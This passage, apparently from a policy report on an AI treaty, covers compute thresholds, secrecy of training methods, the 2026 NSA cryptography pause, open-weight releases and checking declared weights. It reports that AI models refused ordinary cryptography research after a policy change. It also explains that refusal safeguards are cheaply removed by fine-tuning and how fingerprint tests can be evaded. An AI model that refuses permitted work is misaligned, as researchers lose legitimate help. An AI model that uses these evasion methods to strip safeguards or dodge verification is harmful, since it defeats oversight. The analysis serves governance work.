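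| 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 47 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could match a listed model after a year while staying well below the 10²⁶ threshold. The training run would also be easier to hide, since a three-month run of 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations takes only about 1,600 chips, too few for satellites to find reliably.

These rates are a poor forecast for 2026. The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so they leave out newer methods such as training models to reason at length. Later work also suggests that a single halving time is too simple, because the gains from better algorithms depend on the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern methods with LSTMs, an older type of network. For performance that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations,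 all the innovations it tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from better algorithms could be as little as 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. The gains were much larger at the scale of 2023's biggest models.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the improvement at that scale, measured logarithmically. If the total gain were 10,000-fold, for example, the switch would contribute 10,000^0.72, or about 760-fold, and everything else together about 13-fold. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

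If a new method is more useful to someone with more computing power, a secret programme with few chips would gain less from a stolen insight than a frontier laboratory would. This would help a treaty, because limits on chips would also limit the value of insights. But the small experiments, at 10¹⁶ operations, are a ten-billionth of the threshold, so they are weak evidence about a hidden run of 10²⁴.

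Uneven progress also makes the threshold harder to maintain. Cutting it by a fixed percentage every year would make it too strict in quiet years and much too loose after another advance as large as the transformer. Still, Ho and colleagues found that increases in computing power contributed more to performance than better algorithms did, which is a reason to keep chips at the centre of an agreement.

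### Insights, recipes and skill

Knowledge of how to train models can leave a laboratory through a paper, a conversation or an employee who changes jobs. Outsiders can also infer it from a product. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its architecture, and rivals can learn even from a closed model that a capability is possible.

Keeping a training method secret may protect a lead for only a few months, as OpenAI's o1 shows. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length, but it kept the details secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several mathematics and programming tests, and published a paper on its method. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so this doesn't prove that anything leaked.

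Detailed recipes and code are more likely to leak through theft, because they are long and exist as files. The US National Security Agency (NSA) said in December 2026 that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). An investigator who finds a copied code repository can prove theft, but two laboratories with the same idea may have each thought of it independently.

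The skill of an experienced team is the hardest to steal. Engineers learn from failed runs which warning signs matter and which small experiments mislead, and they may never write this down. A rival usually has to hire them to get this knowledge, so controlling it would mean restricting where they can work. Governments can restrict staff with security clearances this way, but doing so for a whole industry would be severe.

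AI systems that do research may weaken all these barriers. A model that can design and run experiments holds some of a good researcher's skill in its weights, and its owner can run many copies at once. It can also help one laboratory work out methods that another is keeping secret. A treaty might therefore limit the spread of dangerous methods better by controlling the weights of the strongest research models than by listing the methods.

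The value of secrecy also depends on how long it lasts. If computing requirements halve every eight months and a rival learns every new method three months late, the rival needs

2^(3/8) ≈ 1.3

times as much computing power to keep up. A delay of one year raises the figure to 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. Those are useful advantages, but a rival with enough chips could overcome either of them.

### Four ways to treat know-how

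The simplest option is to list no know-how and control only weights and chips, regularly revising the threshold. This would spare researchers any new restrictions, and the 2025 US entry on model weights took much the same approach. But the limits would keep weakening, and the parties might not hear of a secret method until someone had used it.

A second possibility is to list specific know-how, as China's draft does with methods for optimising training and inference. This can work as an export control, because a company that sells a method abroad usually signs a contract that officials can review. It works badly as a limit on possession, because a state can't prove to inspectors that its engineers have forgotten how to train a model, the way it can prove that it has destroyed a missile. A treaty could realistically ban only the transfer of know-how, and inspectors would rarely detect transfers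 made in conversation.

Governments could instead classify sensitive methods from the moment someone creates them, as the United States does with Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. This would cover private inventors who never sign an export contract. But it would make verification harder, because an engineer who explained a classified training method to a foreign inspector would be breaking national law unless the treaty provided for inspectors cleared by every party. Each government would also decide for itself what to classify, so the same method could be secret in one country and taught at universities in another.

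The remaining option is to restrict activities instead of information. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, take this approach in the draft agreement that would also cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The draft would prohibit research that advances towards artificial superintelligence and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. The second category would presumably include ways to train a large model on many small, scattered groups of chips, since inspectors would mostly be watching large data centres.

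The draft needs a rule on research because its cap on training would otherwise lose its effect. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, then after about 53 months 10²⁴ operations will achieve what once took 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁴, a hundred times lower than the US and Chinese thresholds, would by then allow the same results those thresholds allowed at the start.

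Activities leave more evidence than ideas do. A research programme has staff, a budget and records of how it used its chips, and inspectors could interview the people who worked on it. States already declare some nuclear research on this basis. If new methods give their largest gains at large scale, researchers also need big experiments to find out which ideas work, and these are easier to notice. A mathematician who improves a training algorithm on paper leaves almost no trace, though a government that wanted to use the result would still need to test it.

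Scher and colleagues propose combining legal prohibitions with several forms of verification, and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Their first category also requires difficult judgements, because research into why a model makes mistakes can make it safer, but the findings may show how to train a more capable one.

### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

No government has tried any of these restrictions on AI training methods across the whole field. But in late 2026, the United States tried to contain similar knowledge about mathematical weaknesses in encryption that researchers had found while working with AI models.

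The first such discoveries were public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

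The companies handled later findings differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect new US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

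The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, gave some outside confirmation. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer as calling the discovery new and valid. The companies did not say they had found the same weaknesses, so this may not be rediscovery. It does suggest that laboratories with similarly capable models can reach important results in the same field within months of each other.

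*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic had been holding back since October. The NSA was also reportedly considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at any significant findings. Another proposed rule would limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses.

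It is unclear how complete the pause was. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) confirmed that the administration had asked for one, but could not establish whether every company agreed. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

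If the reports are right, officials used the same method as in the 1960s, when they asked four companies to stop private work on gas centrifuges. A request can work quickly when only a few companies have the necessary models, and it needs no legal definition of the forbidden research. It has no force over a laboratory in another country. Officials feared that China could steal the American work, according to VandeHei, but a pause does not stop Chinese researchers from making the same discoveries themselves.

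The proposed first look would also be a poor model for a treaty. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting US systems, so other governments would suspect it of using the weaknesses before anyone could fix them. An international body that collected secret training methods would face similar suspicion, because every party would want what its staff learned.

### Objections and replies

Academic researchers have the most immediate complaint. On 8 December, Anthropic announced that customers could no longer use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or solve the mathematical problems on which its security depends. The cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that AI models were already refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary research that the models would have helped with weeks earlier. He argues that engineers need these models to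 understand the new weaknesses and design replacements. He fears the restrictions could eventually let the NSA suppress independent academic cryptography, as promising students go abroad and other researchers join companies where they work in secret.

Anthropic expected the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That is a weak reply to Grubbs, because so few users are cryptographers that a rule could block most of their work and still stay below that figure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead defended government control by arguing that encryption was a special case because the state has a strong interest in it.

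Shafi Goldwasser takes a middle position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure when people need time to fix a weakness. But she opposes slowing discovery itself, because cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attacks. Her case for careful disclosure would apply to a training method only if people had something to fix before the method was published.

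Restrictions on AI training research would affect far more people than restrictions on code-breaking. Supporters could limit the damage by covering only experiments above a certain amount of computing power. Few universities can afford experiments that large, so most academics could continue as before. The restrictions would miss theoretical work and small experiments, but this gap is less worrying given the evidence that gains grow with scale.

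Vague boundaries are a harder problem. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards might block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory. The boundary between permitted and restricted work would be at least as unclear for AI. For example, a better way to remove duplicate pages from web text could stop a model from memorising private information and also make training more efficient. An expert body could rule on such cases, but it would have to work quickly in a field that produces a huge number of papers, and cautious researchers might abandon a project instead of waiting.

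More precise rules can also reveal what their drafters want to hide. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes how outsiders tried to identify the secret weaknesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to use ordinary computers to attack a common type of encryption based on 256-bit elliptic curves. Nobody had officially confirmed this, and Soghoian warns that such clues may be inaccurate, but foreign intelligence services could read the same guidance.

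A treaty entry on training methods could give similar clues. If it named a technique for training one model across distant data centres with almost no loss of speed, every rival would learn that the technique existed and was worth pursuing. The parties could keep the entry confidential, but then most researchers could not tell whether they had broken it. They could also word it more broadly, but it would then cover more harmless work. Defenders of a precise entry can reasonably reply that a clue is much less useful than a method. However, the wartime secret about graphite was whether the material would work in a reactor, and for some training ideas, the fact that they work may likewise be most of the secret.

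Some critics think that any such control would fail. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, arguing that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. This argument is strong against one country acting alone, but weaker against a treaty that also binds the foreign companies. Under such a treaty, however, each side would have to trust that the other's mathematicians had stopped.

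A delay can be worthwhile even without a permanent monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has switched, a weakness in the old algorithms will matter much less, although an attacker could still use it to read messages recorded earlier. An improved training method, by contrast, stays useful until someone invents a better one, so the value of keeping it secret depends on what the parties do in the meantime, such as building a verification system or lowering their threshold.

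To choose a new threshold, the parties would need to know how much computing power the best secret methods save, but not how the methods work. Each developer could tell a testing body the fewest operations it had used to reach an agreed score. If a company reported that it now needed 2 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a score that had taken 10²⁶ a year earlier, the parties could cut the threshold to a fifth of its previous level. A company with a secret advantage would have a reason to overstate the number, so the testing body might have to watch a training run to check it.

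## What happens to a listed model once its weights are published?

The US entry of 2025 and China's draft of 2026 both exclude published weights, and most export control regimes have a similar public-domain exclusion. If a treaty copied this exclusion, a developer could take a model off the list by posting its weights on a public website.

### Why nobody can recall a release

To download Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes

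1.56 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁸ ≈ 125,000 seconds,

or about 35 hours. A developer that regretted a release after a weekend would be too late to stop even people with ordinary home connections.

Ordering everyone to delete their copies would not help much. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each is 99.9% likely to obey. The chance that no copy survives is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%.

On average ten copies would remain, and any one of their holders could post the file again.

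The public-domain exclusion makes sense for scientific papers. Scientists need to read and build on each other's work, and officials gain little by licensing the export of something a foreign rival can find in a library. They would likewise gain little by licensing the export of weights that have already been released. But the exclusion also lets a model's owner decide whether the control applies. A state that handed out its sarin to the public would violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas a developer could end its obligations by giving away a listed model, even the day before an inspection.

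A government could use the exclusion in the same way. If a treaty banned it from sending a listed model to an ally, it could ask the developer to publish the weights instead. Its enemies could then download them too, so it would probably not do this with its best military model.

Drafters would also have to define "published". Under the Wassenaar definition, an item doesn't count as published if it carries most kinds of restriction on passing it on. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI. If that clause disqualified the model, the model would stay on the list even though anyone could download it. If the clause didn't disqualify it, developers could keep their models off the list and still control the most profitable uses.

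If the exclusion for published weights also covered stolen ones, a thief could take a model off the list by posting it online. Limiting the exclusion to releases the owner authorised would prevent this, but people who downloaded a stolen model in good faith might then be breaking the law.

### Open weights in late 2026

Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Sharma writes that, by independent measures, the model is within one generation of the most advanced American models.

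Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary widely. Those in Reuters' December story put the gap at only 90 days. But Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders put the country about two years behind because it lacks computing power. Both figures could be reasonable, since a company can match a rival's published model fairly quickly and still be far from able to train the next one. Neither directly measures the lag between open and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and American companies have stronger unreleased models.

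It is also uncertain whether any open-weight model has passed 10²⁶ training operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. For Kimi K3, the answer depends on how many of its 2.8 trillion parameters it uses for each token. If it used all of them, it would have passed 10²⁶ operations after

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10¹² tokens,

well under half the data that Meta used for Llama 3.1. If it used only 100 billion at a time, it would have needed about 167 trillion tokens, more than ten times as much data as Meta used. Large models usually use only a fraction of their parameters, so Kimi K3 could be close to the frontier and still fall below the compute threshold.

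Open releases at this level may not continue. In July, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted that Chinese companies would soon stop releasing their frontier weights. Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving towards a system that would let companies release basic models freely, require official review of frontier ones, and keep the most sensitive in China. The October draft was milder than that for most models because it promised automatic licences for open releases.

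### The American argument over Kimi K3

By early September the Trump administration was reportedly considering several responses to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Sharma describes a plan to put the company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations, and another to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List.

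None of these measures could remove Kimi K3 from computers that already held it. Putting Moonshot AI on the Entity List could make it harder for the company to buy chips to train a successor, and liability for hosting Kimi K3 would reduce the number of Americans using it.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. In the text that Microsoft (2026) posted in August, the signatories acknowledged that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they opposed a ban, arguing that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models.

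The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, replies that giving both sides the same model is bad because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. He thinks defenders need earlier access to a better model. The lag between closed and open models can give defenders this head start if they use it. But many small organisations won't have access to the best closed models or the staff to act on what they find. There may also be no flaw to patch if a model helps someone make a pathogen.

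Other critics of a ban accept that some regulation is necessary. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety tests for Chinese models, as for any others. Brookings, another think tank, warns that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It cites US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices for American buyers.

### What open weights are good for

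Researchers who have the weights can study how a model works inside, repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and check a developer's safety results. A hosted model can change or disappear, as it did for the UK's AI Security Institute in June 2026. However, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that open models don't reveal the data and training logic behind them, which it regards as the true source code of an advanced AI system.

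Open weights also let small companies compete. Brookings gives the example of a harness, the software that adapts a model to a task such as programming. Anyone can build a harness for an open model, while the owner of a closed model will build only a few. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* reports that developers had built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama series. But it adds that most progress at the frontier has come from closed models, so openness may do more to spread and adapt AI than to advance it.

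Countries without frontier laboratories have a further reason to want open weights. A government that has downloaded a model can run it on its own machines and keep it even if relations with the supplier break down. Sharma reports that Malaysians describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", and that developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately built on both American and Chinese ones. The June order on Anthropic's models strengthened this argument, because foreign customers lost access overnight.

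This independence is only partial. In Sharma's view, countries come to depend on the next release and the chips, cloud services and trained staff that go with it. *Stanford FSI's AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026) considers a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware that middle powers could share, but says it would work only if they agreed on standards and bought together. Still, a country that can change suppliers next year has more bargaining power than one that can only rent.

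### Safeguards that anyone can remove

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with the weights can fine-tune it to comply instead, and this takes very little computing power. For a trillion-parameter model and 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, one pass through the examples takes

6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or less than two hours of work for a single chip at the speed used earlier, although the model would need several chips to hold it.

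An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press argues that the ease of removing safeguards from open models is a poor reason to exempt them from safety rules, because people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but the owner of a closed model can refuse to offer fine-tuning, watch for abuse and close accounts, and nobody can do this for a copy of an open model on a private server.

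Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks and reported that the protection lasted through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat this method.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models strongly resisted relearning this knowledge during fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. However, fine-tuning on that scale takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or three and a half hours on one chip, so a determined attacker could train for much longer. The models could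 also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, since finding a software flaw draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A treaty's testing body should therefore fine-tune a model before approving its release, to see what it can do without its safeguards.

### Five options for a treaty

The parties to the treaty could leave published weights uncontrolled, control their first release, or restrict what happens after release. A single state outside the treaty could weaken most of these approaches.

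| Option | Who must act | What it stops | What one outside state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt published weights | Nobody | Private transfers of closed weights | Publish a model that makes listing similar closed ones pointless |
| Require a licence before release | Developers and officials | Dangerous first releases within the treaty | Publish an equally capable model |
| Raise the threshold to the best open model | The testing body | Private transfers of closed models above that level | Take more models off the list with each strong release |
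| Control hosting, large-scale running and fine-tuning | Cloud companies and their governments | Heavy use and modification on rented chips | Serve foreign customers, as far as its own chips allow |
| Require repositories to delist | Websites that distribute models | Easy downloads | Host the same file |

The exemption is the easiest option to administer and does not restrict academic research. But it relies on companies having commercial reasons to keep their best models closed, and those reasons may be weaker than they seem. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot AI's revenue from paid access tripled after it released Kimi K3. A government could also pay a company to publish.

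**A licence before release** applies at the only stage when officials can still keep the weights private. Just Security proposes assessing each model's risks, with independent oversight. Developers could then release low-risk models widely and limit high-risk ones to vetted researchers. The assessment would consider what is already available and to whom. A new model might add little to what a major power can do with its own closed models, but give a small group an ability it could not get elsewhere.

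The Tech Policy Press article argues that governments must ban models that fail review, including open-weight ones, or the reviews will have no force. Opponents say a national ban would mainly stop legitimate companies and researchers. This objection applies most strongly to models already online. If a developer has not yet released a model's weights, a ban can work, provided the developer obeys and nobody steals them.

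The parties would need to publish the standard that their officials apply. By October 2026, the United States had what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models, but the administration had not released the system's text or said which models it covered. If a treaty party had such a system, other governments could not tell whether that party was reviewing dangerous releases or quietly favouring its own companies.

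**A rising threshold** would work much like the one in the 2025 US entry. Transformer supported a reported US plan of this kind, which would speed up the release of American models no more capable than the leading open Chinese ones. Suppose a treaty lists three closed models that score 85, 78 and 72 on a hacking test, and a company outside the treaty publishes the weights of another model that scores 80. The models that scored 78 and 72 would come off the list.

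If releases from within the treaty also counted, a company could remove its own closed models from control by publishing a model nearly as good. The parties could prevent this by counting only licensed releases and releases from states outside the treaty. They should also compare models on each dangerous ability separately. The 2025 US entry used an aggregate of benchmarks, so a published model that was excellent at mathematics might have outranked a closed one that was better at designing pathogens.

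Controls on services are the most promising option after a release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The need for chips is a plausible chokepoint. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, slightly more than the 1,536 gigabytes of memory in the eight-chip server described earlier. Running the full model at a good speed therefore requires a second server, and most users will rent access instead.

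Large hosts are also easier to identify than people who download a file. Kimi K3's licence already requires them to negotiate with Moonshot AI. A treaty could require them to register with their governments, check large customers and refuse to fine-tune a model for prohibited purposes. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favours focusing on the firms that provide access, and opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims. The 2025 US rule set a precedent by directing cloud providers to question certain customers who were training listed models.

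A state outside the treaty could still offer the model as a service, but the number of chips it has would limit the scale. With 10,000 chips, at 16 per copy, it could run 625 copies of Kimi K3. That would be a substantial service because each copy could serve many users, but the treaty parties could restrict the state's supply of new chips. Publishing the weights, by contrast, takes only one ordinary server. Controls on services would not stop a criminal group from running the model on two servers of its own, and they would do little about smaller models that fit on one server.

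Delisting a model from hosting sites would make it harder to find and slow the growth of new variants. This might be worthwhile if a dangerous model had been online for only a few minutes. After a few days, people could get copies from each other or from a site in a country outside the treaty. Converting the weights to another format would also defeat a filter based on the file's hash. Delisting could also make research harder, because only scientists who followed the rule would lose access.

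A treaty could require licences for first releases, control services that use models whose weights become public anyway, and raise its threshold only when someone outside the treaty publishes a better model. Its effect would still depend heavily on which countries joined. On 13 June 2026, the day after the US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the release was probably not a direct response, and its timing doesn't show that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's models. But customers who had just lost access to those models could see that one government did not control the whole market.

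### Would a release licence restrict speech?

American courts treated source code as protected speech in the Bernstein and Junger cases, but those cases did not decide whether weights have the same protection. A treaty would not avoid the question, because it could not override the US Constitution.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting weights would be lawful because it targets what the weights do. It argues that weights generally express nothing, and that courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive. Another Lawfare essay argues that there is no general right to distribute weights and contrasts them with the source code in *Bernstein*, which people could read.

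A third Lawfare essay disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to be "pure speech", though it concedes that this is contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a rule and to restrict no more speech than necessary. A rule covering every model above 10²⁶ operations would be hard to defend because it would include harmless models.

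The case against First Amendment protection seems stronger for the weights themselves, since nobody reads a weight file to learn its author's opinions. But a court might still be concerned about restricting people who use the model to write. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, and probably protects text from a language model when someone uses the model as a tool. They also classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. A licensing scheme could therefore face a First Amendment challenge even if weights were not speech.

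Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the status of weights is unclear but argues that any system for licensing them should have free-speech protections. These protections would be a sensible precaution for a treaty, because if a court struck down the American licensing scheme after the treaty took effect, US companies could publish listed models while companies elsewhere still needed permission.

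To meet the Bernstein judges' objections to the encryption rules, a release licence could depend on a published test score, with 60 days for officials to decide and a quick appeal to a judge. Officials who refused a licence would have to show the judge what the model could do, perhaps in a closed hearing if the details would help an attacker.

If officials miss the deadline for deciding on a release, letting it go ahead would protect speech and discourage delay, but nobody could reverse it if the model turned out to be dangerous. Keeping the weights private would avoid that risk, but an open model that waits a year for approval may be obsolete by the time it comes out. An automatic court hearing when the deadline expires would be a reasonable compromise, with the weights staying private until the judge rules.

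### What would a ban involve?

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty (a country's control over its own technology). A ban could apply to publishing, downloading, hosting or possessing weights. A publishing ban would bind perhaps a few dozen developers of advanced models, whereas a possession ban would cover everyone who had downloaded one.

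Existing US restrictions are much narrower than a true download ban, which Sharma doubts would be lawful. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. For example, a defence bill in December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Officials can enforce a rule like this because they control the computers and the budget.

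Even physical equipment is hard to remove once people depend on it. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese telecoms equipment from rural American networks, and approved costs later reached $4.98 billion. Sharma reports that the work was still unfinished six years on. The network owners knew where that equipment was, whereas a government enforcing a ban on possessing published weights would have to search private computers for a file that its owner could rename, encrypt or copy onto a drive.

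A ban on new releases would be more practical, but countries without frontier laboratories would have good reason to oppose it, because they would lose future open models while the countries that wrote the treaty kept their closed ones. In July 2026, Xi Jinping made a rival offer, presenting China as a provider of open-source AI and promising to help developing countries build their own abilities. The day before, 29 countries had established the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai.

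A treaty could compete with that offer by guaranteeing these countries access to hosted versions of listed models and continued open releases of models below the capability tier. Hosted access alone would probably not be enough, because a government that can download a free model has little reason to accept one that a foreign power can switch off.

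## What would a declaration of model weights contain, and how could it be checked?

Whichever models a treaty lists, inspectors will start from the owners' reports and then have to check that these are correct and complete. Checking that a declared model is what its owner says is easier than searching for hidden copies, because the inspectors have a particular file to examine and the owner's permission to examine it.

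### What owners would report

The EU already uses a similar form, the *Model Documentation Form*, which has fields for a model's name, its release date, any earlier models it modifies and, where available, evidence of authenticity such as a secure hash. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must keep this documentation for at least ten years and show it to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A treaty form would also have to cover models that never go on sale, and record who holds each model and where.

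| Field | What the owner would report | Why it might object |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Name, parameter count, precision and hash of the weight file | Little reason to |
| Training compute | Total operations, stage by stage | With the test scores, shows how efficient its methods are |
| Dates | End of training and first use | Reveals unreleased models |
| Test results | Agreed scores, with the number of attempts and the budget | Reveals strengths and weaknesses |
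| Storage sites | Every site that holds the weights | Tells thieves where to look |
| Custodians | Everyone able to copy or decrypt the weights | Tells spies whom to bribe or threaten |
| Transfers | Date, recipient and purpose | Exposes customers and military users |
| Derivatives | Hash of each variant and how the owner made it | Reveals product plans, and there may be hundreds |

Companies would probably object most to declaring storage sites and custodians. Armed forces would object to almost every field, since a rival could learn even from a date that a military model exists.

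Owners could declare the sites that hold a model's weights and report each transfer to a new site or holder. The declaration shouldn't require the number of copies, because a busy service loads the model onto new servers and deletes it from others all day. Any count would be wrong within hours.

### Committing to a file without showing it

An owner can fix the identity of a weight file without revealing its contents, using a cryptographic commitment:

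1. The owner runs the file through an agreed hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.
2. It sends those 64 characters to the treaty body, which records the date. The weights stay on the owner's servers.
3. When inspectors visit, a computer that both sides have examined reads the file and calculates the hash again. At a gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes.
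4. If the two hashes match, the owner has produced the file it declared.

Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the weights. Nor can the owner prepare two different files with the same hash and show whichever one suits it. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A billion computers that each made a trillion attempts a second would need

2¹²⁸ ÷ 10²¹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds,

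or about 11 billion years.

The same technique could protect the sensitive fields. An owner could hash the entry for each storage site separately and submit only the hashes. Inspectors would pick a few at random, and the owner would reveal those entries. The owner couldn't change the list undetected after learning which sites the inspectors had picked, and the treaty body would never hold a full list of sites. The owner would have to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone could hash the address of every known data centre and look for matches.

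A commitment proves only that a file has not changed. The owner could have committed to a weaker model, or to random numbers. Because any change to a file gives it a new hash, an inspector who finds an unknown hash can't tell from it whether the file is a harmless model or a listed one that has been briefly fine-tuned.

### Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning

Inspectors can recognise a derivative by comparing its weights with those of the original model. Developers start training from random numbers, and each layer of a model contains thousands of interchangeable units. If two laboratories train models separately, the 37th unit in a layer of one model would resemble the 37th unit in the same layer of the other only by chance. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so each unit in a fine-tuned copy still resembles the unit in the same position in the original.

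Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. In its simplest form, a program measures how similar two models are, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to give the highest similarity, so with 99 shuffles it would do so only one time in 100. The researchers also found a faster calculation that can give much smaller probabilities without more shuffles.

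Researchers compared all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been fine-tuned on another 750 billion tokens, equal to more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

A cheater can defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that matches up corresponding units first. It gave a result close to zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch, and it traced the layers of a pruned Llama model to its larger parent. The second test has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, although its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked as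 expected.

False alarms would matter a great deal to a treaty body. If inspectors compared 1,000 unknown files with 50 listed models, they would make 50,000 comparisons. A false alarm rate of 1% would then produce about 500 false accusations, while a rate of one in a million would probably produce none. *SELF* (2025), which proposes another fingerprint, says that earlier methods based on weights often have high false positive rates or fail when someone manipulates the weights. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) lists quantisation and small adapter-style changes among the things fingerprints still need to handle better. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to establish how closely two models are related, separating models of independent origin from those in the same series and those that share a base.

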